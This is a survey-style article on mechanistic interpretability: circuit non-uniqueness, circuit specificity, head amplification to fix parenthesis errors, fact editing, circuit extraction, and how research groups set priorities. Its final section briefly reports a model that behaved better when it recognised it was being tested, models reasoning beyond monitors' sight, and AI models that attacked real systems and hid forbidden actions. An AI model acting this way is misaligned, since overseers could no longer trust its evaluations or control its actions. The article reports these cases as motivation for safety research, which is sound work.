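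The results do not fully support this conclusion. Removing the first circuit left the model performing at about chance, even though more than 90% of the second circuit's edges were still in place. If the second circuit were a separate working mechanism, we would expect it to keep working. It may depend on the 96 edges it shares with the first, or it may work only when the rest of the model is inactive.

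Accuracy is also a lenient standard. If eight edges in a model each add 1 to the logit difference, any four of them give the right answer, so a search could find two circuits with no edges in common, both with perfect accuracy. But the intact model uses all eight, and each circuit is half of one mechanism. Chen and colleagues give a similar mathematical explanation. A model has so many possible subsets of edges that different ones will add up to nearly the same result. Finding many circuits therefore doesn't show that the model contains many separate mechanisms.

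A stricter objective makes the circuits more alike. When Chen and colleagues used a different method, Edge Pruning, to train masks only to get the answer right, the least similar pair of circuits overlapped by 6.4%. When the masks had to match the model's whole output distribution, the least similar pair overlapped by 34%, which is still far from a unique circuit. The search method ACDC also found different circuits when the researchers changed the order in which it tested the heads within a layer, and another method, EAP, did so when they changed only the names in the prompts.

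### What a model could use and what it does use

The smallest circuit that Chen and colleagues found has three edges: from the token embeddings to the first feed-forward layer, from that layer to the values of head L10H7, and from L10H7 to the output. With every other edge set to zero, this circuit ranks the right name above the wrong one 86.7% of the time.

L10H7 is the copy-suppression head, which lowers the scores of tokens it attends to. In the intact model, it attends mainly to "Mary", so it lowers the score of the right answer. In the three-edge circuit, its queries and keys receive no information about the words, so it probably spreads its attention evenly. "John" occurs twice and "Mary" once, so the head would then lower the score of "John" more. If this inference from the edges is right, the circuit gets the answer by a method that the intact model does not use.

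The edges do matter to the full model, however. Removing any one of them left accuracy at 99.8% or higher, but removing any two cut it to about 31%. An optimised mask can therefore select connections that matter but combine them in a way the model does not.

To find out whether the intact model works the same way as the circuit selected by a learned mask, researchers need evidence from ordinary runs, such as where the heads attend and what information passes between them. The original study of the Mary and John circuit included this kind of evidence, but most automatic searches don't.

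### Many circuits that do the same thing

Two circuits can look different and still carry out the same computation. Bayat Makou and colleagues tested this on one task, continuing a repeated sequence of unrelated words, while varying how common the words were. They drew the words from four frequency bands, added a control condition that mixed the bands, and ran ACDC three times per condition on each of five Pythia models, which gave 75 circuits.

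Circuits for the same word-frequency band overlapped slightly more than circuits for different bands, and in four of the five models the circuits for rare words were larger. A researcher who compared only the circuit diagrams might conclude that models copy rare and common words differently.

The researchers then tested what the differing edges do. They started with the edges common to all five conditions, added the edges found for only one band, and measured the gain in accuracy on that band and on the others. Specialised edges would raise accuracy mainly on the band they were found for.

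| Model | Overlap, same band | Overlap, different bands | Gain on other conditions, as a share of gain on own band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 79.5% | 76.3% | 81% |
| Pythia-160M | 58.9% | 55.7% | 93% |
| Pythia-410M | 44.6% | 43.0% | 96% |
| Pythia-1B | 47.8% | 46.5% | 94% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 38.5% | 36.6% | 97% |

The edges helped almost as much on the other conditions. Only 1% to 2% of them appeared in all three runs. In the largest model, even two runs on the same band shared well under half of their edges, yet circuits from different runs performed equally well on each other's data. Bayat Makou and colleagues call this "phantom specialization".

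The procedure was also tested on small transformers trained to follow two rules, to check that it could detect specialisation. A cue at the start of the prompt indicated whether to copy from the prompt or answer from a memorised table. Ablations confirmed that copying relied on attention heads and table lookup on feed-forward layers. Circuits for the two rules overlapped by only 21%, compared with 79% for circuits for the same rule, and edges specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other. The procedure can therefore detect a real difference, at least in a model built to have one.

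The main result also held when the researchers repeated the core tests on subject-verb agreement. But their circuits do not distinguish between token positions, so they might not capture specialisation that depends on where in the prompt an edge is active.

The circuits could vary because the search is unstable, because many small subgraphs are equally valid, or because the model has several independent routes to the answer. Bayat Makou and colleagues have direct evidence for the first two explanations. Chen and colleagues favour the third, but establishing it would require further experiments that ablate several circuits in the same model.

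### Testing the edges a search selected

The way researchers score a circuit can hide these differences. An edge-level test keeps only the edges the search selected. The looser source-level test keeps every edge leaving the selected parts, so it measures whether the circuit contains the right parts but is a weak check of whether the connections in the diagram are right.

Bayat Makou and colleagues tested the edges common to all five conditions and found accuracies of 0.51 to 0.99 with the source-level test but 0.12 to 0.62 with the edge-level test. The gap was widest in the largest model. A circuit that lacks most of the connections it needs can look almost complete in a source-level test.

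Edges that recur across conditions are more informative than those in any single circuit. In every model above 70 million parameters, edges found in at least three of the five conditions recovered nearly all of the full circuits' accuracy. Previous-token and induction heads were concentrated in the part common to all conditions. In the largest model, this common part contained all 25 heads with the typical induction attention pattern.

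Claims about the exact edges are therefore much less reliable than claims about the roles of the main heads. Two searches may produce diagrams that differ in half their parts, yet both include the heads that find the earlier match and copy what followed it.

### Two mechanisms in one circuit

A single circuit can also combine several mechanisms. Rai and colleagues showed this by searching for one circuit on a mixture of two unrelated tasks, addition and recalling which object is in which box. They used EAP-IG on Llama 3.1 8B and kept the top 5% of edges.

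| Prompts used for the search | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Boxes only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The mixed circuit is at least as faithful on each task as the circuit found for that task alone, so one cannot tell from its score that it contains two mechanisms. Of its edges, 28% are in both single-task circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the box circuit and 2% in neither.

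This happens because the search averages each edge's score over all the prompts. An edge that scores 8 on half the prompts and 0 on the rest averages 4, so it ranks above an edge that scores 3 on every prompt. The average does not show that the first edge is unused on half the prompts.

Even a single task may contain several mechanisms. Rai and colleagues made 32 variants of four tasks by changing the difficulty, the sentence structure or the subject matter. They found a circuit for each variant and tested it on related variants in up to three models.

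| Task | Both circuits transfer | Only one transfers | Neither transfers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mary and John | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Objects in boxes | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Repeated sequences | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Both circuits transferred in only 43 of 136 pairs. Some failures were large. In Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit for recalling the first object in a list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on its own prompts but 0.27 on prompts that asked about the eighth object.

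These counts may overstate how fragmented the tasks are. Rai and colleagues counted a failure whenever the shortfall was larger than the noise in the test scores, so a small but reliable drop counts the same as a collapse. When a circuit transfers in only one direction, the harder variant may use everything the easier one does and something more. Even a large failure can come from a missing connection. For example, when Nainani and colleagues repeated both names in the Mary and John sentences, they found the same heads with additional connections. The seven pairs in which neither circuit transferred, 5% of the total, are the best evidence for different mechanisms.

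Rai and colleagues suggest grouping prompts before searching for circuits. They score every edge on each prompt, group prompts with similar scores, and find a separate circuit for each group. The method needs no labels, and the circuits it found for different groups worked on different prompts. They treat the groups as hypotheses about where mechanisms differ. This is reasonable because whatever makes repeated searches give different circuits can also make edge scores differ between prompts.

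According to Bayat Makou and colleagues, Franco and colleagues found that circuits for individual Mary and John prompts fall into families that depend on the sentence template. A name mover head can keep its general role across templates while carrying quite different internal signals.

A high faithfulness score therefore supports a claim about the set of prompts as a whole, but the model may still treat individual prompts differently. To claim that a circuit explains a task, researchers also have to test it on variants they did not use in the search.

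### Parts that every task needs

A circuit may be necessary for a task only because it contains parts that the model needs for almost everything. Li and Subramani examined this in five models on six tasks, including addition, Boolean logic, the Mary and John sentences and school science questions. For each of 1,000 prompts per task, they took the highest-scoring 10% of units as that prompt's circuit, $C_i$. The task's circuit, $S$, contained the units that appeared in at least half of the prompts' circuits.

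They measured consistency as the average share of a prompt's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit:

$$\text{reuse} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{|S \cap C_i|}{|C_i|}$$

The specificity test compared how much accuracy on a task fell after ablating that task's own circuit with how much it fell, on average, after ablating the circuits for the other five tasks. If ablating the addition circuit lowers addition accuracy by 60 points, and ablating the other circuits lowers it by an average of 58, the gap is only 2 points.

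| Units | Median reuse, EAP-IG | Median reuse, relevance patching | Specificity gap, EAP-IG | Specificity gap, relevance patching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Components | 88.6% | 78.4% | 0.7 points | 5.4 points |
| Neurons | 3.9% | 4.5% | 29.4 points | 26.8 points |

In circuits of whole components, much the same components mattered on every prompt, but removing another task's circuit did about as much damage as removing the task's own. Circuits of neurons were specific to their task, but few of the neurons that mattered on one prompt mattered on most of the others. In Gemma 2 2B, circuits of learned features were about as specific as circuits of neurons and only slightly more consistent across prompts.

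Feed-forward layers explain much of the overlap. In Llama 3.2 3B, 17 components appeared in all six circuits found with EAP-IG. Of these, 14 were feed-forward layers and three were attention heads, one of which mostly attended to the marker at the start of the text. Removing a whole feed-forward layer also removes neurons that other tasks need, so we would expect a lack of specificity at this level.

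Li and Subramani also tested the components that were in one task's circuit but not in another's. For most tasks, removing these components hurt performance on other tasks about as much as on their own, or more. Addition was the exception, as removing its exclusive components eliminated 95% of the accuracy on addition and 25% of the accuracy on the other tasks.

Shared parts are weak evidence that two tasks use the same algorithm, because unrelated tasks also share many parts. Merullo and colleagues' finding that the name and colour tasks had 78% of important heads in common is therefore weak evidence too. Their intervention on the inhibition heads is better evidence, because it changed the later heads' behaviour as expected from the name circuit.

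### How much depends on the search method

The lack of specificity comes partly from the search method. Li and Subramani found that EAP-IG's component circuits for two different tasks overlapped by an average of 56%. The circuits that EAP-IG and relevance patching found for the same task overlapped by only 23%. A comparison between tasks may therefore reflect the method as much as the model. The contrast between components and neurons, however, held with both methods.

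*Slaying the Hydra* reports a similar preference among attention heads alone. It scores a circuit by how much removing it harms the target task, capped at 1, minus the average harm to other tasks. If removing a circuit destroys 80% of the target behaviour and an average of 20% of the others, the score is 0.6. In Qwen3-1.7B, a version of EAP-IG found circuits that were as necessary as those found by the best methods on four of five tasks. But on three tasks the score was negative, meaning that removing the circuit harmed the other tasks more, on average, than the target task.

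The top heads found by this version of EAP-IG recurred across tasks, with an average overlap of 28%, compared with 12% when researchers patched each head separately. Across all fifteen combinations of models and tasks, the average score was 0.29 for EAP-IG, 0.47 for separate patching and 0.48 for JuntaLearner. Researchers can thus find more task-specific heads by measuring more accurately, without moving to units smaller than heads.

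Low specificity is evidence against the idea that a model has a separate module for each task, removable without affecting anything else, but not against a description of what a head contributes to a particular task. A name mover can do something useful in many sentences, and knowing that it copies "Mary" in one of them still helps explain that prediction. Similarly, finding different neurons for different prompts doesn't mean that each prompt has its own algorithm. Two addition problems can involve different neurons because the numbers are different, even if all of those neurons follow the same kind of rule.

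## What circuit findings have been used for

A correct account of how a model reaches an answer should let people predict when the model will fail, correct the failure, or remove the parts that a task doesn't need. Researchers used the Mary and John circuit to predict that GPT-2 small would make errors on sentences that repeated both names, and the model did make far more errors on them. Repairing, editing and compressing a model also test such an account, although an intervention can work for reasons its designers didn't have in mind.

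### Correcting unbalanced parentheses

Language models that can write working programs still sometimes write the wrong number of closing parentheses. Rai, Moran and colleagues (2025), in *Failure by Interference*, looked for the cause in seven models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. Their prompts end in an unfinished line of Python such as `print(str(str(str(819`, which needs four closing parentheses. The models have a separate token for each number of closing parentheses from one to four, so the task is to choose among four tokens.

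The researchers scored every head, and the neurons most relevant to these tokens, by projecting its output onto the vocabulary and checking whether the right token ranked above the other three. Most of the accurate heads and neurons were accurate for only one of the four cases, but a few did better. In CodeLlama 7B, head L30H0 was right almost every time in all four cases, while the whole model averaged 96%. This head attends mainly to the name of the first function that still needs closing.

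Most components also raised right and wrong tokens together. One CodeLlama neuron helps both when the answer is one parenthesis, by activating negatively, and when the answer is four, by activating positively. But its positive activation also raises the token for three parentheses.

Rai and colleagues conclude that the models fail because many unreliable components outweigh a few reliable ones. Suppose the reliable heads raise the logit for four parentheses by 2 relative to the logit for three, and all other components lower it by 3. The model then scores three higher by 1. Multiplying the reliable heads' output by 1.6 raises their contribution to 3.2, so the model scores four higher by 0.2.

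To make the repair, the researchers ranked heads by how many of the four cases they handled and how selectively they promoted the right token. They then multiplied the top heads' outputs by a fixed number between 1.1 and 2 at every position. With up to 60 heads amplified, accuracy on three parentheses reached about 100% in every model, but four parentheses were harder.

| Model | Three, before | Four, before | Four, after |
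|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 49% | 0% | little gain |
| GPT-2 Medium | 93% | 0% | about 100% |
| GPT-2 Large | 88% | 0% | about 100% |
| GPT-2 XL | 0% | 0% | about 100% |
| Llama 2 7B | 100% | 1% | about 100% |
| CodeLlama 7B | 98% | 87% | about 100% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 100% | 83% | about 100% |

Amplifying just five heads raised GPT-2 XL's accuracy on the three-parenthesis task from 0% to 100%. Amplifying neurons instead had little effect, especially in the smaller models.

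The repair did not noticeably harm other programming ability. With 20 heads amplified, CodeLlama solved one fewer of the 164 programming problems in HumanEval, Pythia solved one more, and Llama 2 solved nine more. Amplifying up to 60 heads lowered the scores of CodeLlama and Pythia by 1 to 1.5 points.

These results are strong evidence that the models already had the information they needed, but weaker evidence that unreliable components caused the errors, because amplifying heads that favour the right answer could help whatever caused them. A more direct test would weaken the unreliable components and leave the reliable ones alone. The test prompts differed from those used to choose the heads only in the three-digit number, and the researchers acknowledge that synthetic data may have exaggerated the benefit. The same method raised Pythia's accuracy on multiplication from 14% to 35%, but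 left GPT-2 XL's accuracy on addition at 0%.

In the same study, Rai and colleagues also ranked heads by activation patching, the usual way to find a circuit, and amplified the top ones. This worked about as well in models with over a billion parameters but failed on four parentheses in the three smaller ones. In GPT-2 Medium, amplifying ten heads chosen for their direct effect gave about 100% accuracy, but also amplifying five circuit heads that work at earlier token positions cut it to 4%. Amplifying a head can therefore reduce accuracy even when the task needs that head. These five heads pass information to later parts of the model, which may not work properly when the signal is stronger than usual.

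Researchers can also check a proposed mechanism by testing whether intervening on it repairs a model's errors. Goel and colleagues found that a harmful framing cut accuracy on multiple-choice questions from 100% to 48.1%, and that one intervention restored it to 93%.

### Editing a fact where tracing finds it

Meng and colleagues used causal tracing partly to decide where to edit a fact. Their editing method, ROME, changes the second weight matrix $V$ of one feed-forward layer. To move the Space Needle to Paris, it takes the neuron activations $m_*$ at the last token of "The Space Needle" and finds an output vector $v_*$ that would make the model answer "Paris". It then changes the matrix to

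$$V' = V + u^\top (v_* - m_* V)$$

The vector $u$ satisfies $m_* u^\top = 1$, so the layer outputs exactly $v_*$ for the Space Needle. The method chooses $u$ to have as little effect as possible on other typical inputs. Meng and colleagues found that edits in the middle layers worked well, as they had expected from the tracing results.

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this link for individual facts. They edited each fact at different layers of GPT-J and compared the edit's success with the causal tracing effect at the same layer. The two were almost unrelated. Edits worked better at some layers than at others, but once the layer was known, the tracing result for a particular fact added almost nothing to predicting the edit's success.

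They then tried other kinds of edit, including erasing a fact and strengthening it. Causal tracing helped predict success in only one variant, in which the edit had to make the model give the original answer even though noise hid the subject. This is close to what tracing measures, since tracing also hides the subject with noise. Even in this variant, the layer's number predicted success better than tracing did.

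A simple explanation is that layers add their outputs to the residual stream, so an edit can override the old answer from a layer that doesn't store it. For example, if layer 6 adds 4 to the score of "Seattle", an edit that makes layer 15 add 9 to the score of "Paris" will change the answer without changing whatever layer 6 stores.

One reply is that causal tracing identifies the wrong parts of the model. Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, distinguish parts that affect the output from parts that perform a known step. They edited only the feed-forward layers that look up facts about the subject. These edits were more robust to changes in the question's format, and the models were harder to retrain to give the old answers. This evidence suggests that localisation can help with editing if it is based on an understanding of what the parts do.

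Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, searched for the best possible edit at a given set of locations. In their example, edits at randomly chosen locations could work as well as training the whole model. A successful edit is therefore little evidence that the edited part originally produced the behaviour.

These studies show that finding where information matters to a model's answer is a different problem from finding where to change that answer. A researcher who wants to edit a model therefore has to test the edit itself, including on reworded questions and neighbouring facts. The studies do not show that facts have no location, or that tracing gives wrong results about how information flows on the prompts it tests.

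### Extracting a circuit as a smaller model

In *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference*, García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo (2024) deleted the unneeded parts of GPT-2 small to speed up inference. Ablating those parts would not have made the model faster, because ablated parts still run and overwriting their outputs takes extra time. Their search works like ACDC but tests whole components instead of edges. They replaced each component that made little difference with a constant equal to its average output.

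They tried this on the Mary and John task, the greater-than task, and predicting the last letter of an acronym such as "CEO" from the words it stands for. For each task they made one version that kept all 12 feed-forward layers and one in which those layers could be removed.

| Task | Feed-forward layers | Accuracy | Change from full model, points | Parameters removed | Running time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
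| Acronyms | All kept | 99.9% | +9.3 | 33% | 84% |
| Acronyms | Some removed | 78.6% | −12.0 | 64% | 86% |
| Mary and John | All kept | 100% | +2.9 | 29% | 58% |
| Mary and John | Some removed | 96.5% | −1.7 | 72% | 83% |
| Greater-than | All kept | 100% | 0 | 33% | 78% |
| Greater-than | Some removed | 99.8% | −0.1 | 83% | 88% |

One feed-forward layer has as many weights as 24 heads, so deleting every head would remove only a third of the parameters counted here. That count excludes the embedding table, which the smaller model still needs. With the table included, the smallest greater-than model has about 54 million parameters instead of 124 million, a reduction of about 56%.

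These models lose everything else GPT-2 small can do. This may be acceptable for a device that performs one fixed task, and the lack of specificity that Li and Subramani found in circuits of whole components matters less there. But the tasks were narrow even by the standards of circuit research. The Mary and John model, for example, was given only one of the 15 sentence templates in the data. All three tasks used fixed-length prompts and a single predicted token.

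The accuracy figures can also be misleading. On the greater-than task, a model that always answered "99" would be right every time. García-Carrasco and colleagues suspect that something like this happened in some of their zero-ablation runs, though the results in the table come from mean ablation.

The extracted models also differ from the published circuits. The smaller Mary and John model kept only about 36% of the heads that Wang and colleagues had identified, and the smaller greater-than model kept 25% of the known heads. Some of the missing heads contribute little, and a constant can replace others as long as the prompts all have the same form. Extraction therefore shows how little of the model is enough for a narrow set of prompts, but the intact model may use more.

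For comparison, the researchers trained small transformers from scratch to imitate GPT-2 small. These reached 93% on the greater-than task but at most 13% on the other two. Training from scratch is a weak baseline with so little data, since extraction used only 150 to 250 prompts per batch, but the result shows that reusing trained parts can save data as well as computation.

### What three research groups now prioritise

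The mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind announced in December 2025 that it had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, write that they were disappointed by the progress of such work, including their own. Near-complete reverse-engineering still seemed far out of reach to them, for several reasons:

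- Superposition, especially across layers, makes concepts hard to separate.
- Learned dictionaries leave errors that show no sign of going away.
- Self-repair makes the results of ablation and patching hard to interpret.
- Current models sample long texts, hold conversations and use tools, which makes the algorithm to explain much more complicated than a single prediction.

Nanda and colleagues now judge their work by "proxy tasks", measurable problems on current models that stand in for problems expected with more advanced ones. A major reason was their experience with sparse autoencoders. They spent much of 2024 on these and measured progress mainly by how accurately and sparsely the autoencoders reconstructed activations. They say they learned far more once they tried to use the features. For instance, they had expected classifiers built on sparse features to work better on unfamiliar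 data, but this mostly turned out to be false. They still consider autoencoders useful for discovering things nobody thought to look for.

Nanda and colleagues' main example of the new approach comes from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a misbehaviour rate of 0% on the company's existing alignment tests, but it often recognised that it was being tested. When researchers subtracted a direction associated with this recognition from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%. They found the direction by contrasting a single pair of prompts, without needing a circuit, and autoencoder features did no better. Nanda and colleagues describe ambitious reverse-engineering as one bet among several and don't call for an end to it, but they want its results judged by the same kind of practical test.

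Commenters on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* disagreed about this standard. One argued that it would steer people away from important science, since Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance what their theories would be used for. Another replied that most progress comes from small improvements. The team's proposal permits some research driven by curiosity, because it allows open-ended exploration for a limited time and counts a successful prediction about a model's behaviour as a proxy task.

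Anthropic's interpretability team described a similar shift a year later in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). The team's main aim had been to understand models' mechanisms fully by breaking models into interpretable components and describing how these interact. Over the year before the update, it gave more weight to work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and it started research that describes what models do at other levels of abstraction.

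Lindsey cites present needs as the reason, while the DeepMind team put more emphasis on disappointing progress. People currently catch many problems by reading a model's outputs and written reasoning, but Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve much more without writing down its reasoning than earlier Claude models could, so monitoring may have to rely more on inspecting activations. Claude and other AI models have also attacked real computer systems and tried to hide forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what led to these decisions. Lindsey's team also hopes to predict how training will affect later behaviour.

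Cammarata, at Goodfire, draws nearly the opposite conclusion about reverse-engineering. If neurons are mostly readable, as the essay argues, researchers don't need to train a second network to extract features. They can study the original network's neurons and the connections between them, with AI agents running experiments on a large scale.

Some of the evidence comes from re-examining the image network InceptionV1, where almost none of the neurons in the last layer had been easy to interpret. Cammarata reports that after ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same size and training data, 99% to 100% of them were. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were also broadly interpretable. The smaller ones had neurons for coarser categories, such as one for many kinds of car, rather than for arbitrary mixtures.

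If this holds for language models, it would answer two of the DeepMind team's objections, since there would be less superposition to undo and no dictionary error. Their objections about self-repair and the length of modern tasks would remain. Goodfire's later measurements on a language model mostly test whether people can describe and predict neurons, not whether they can use those descriptions to repair a model.
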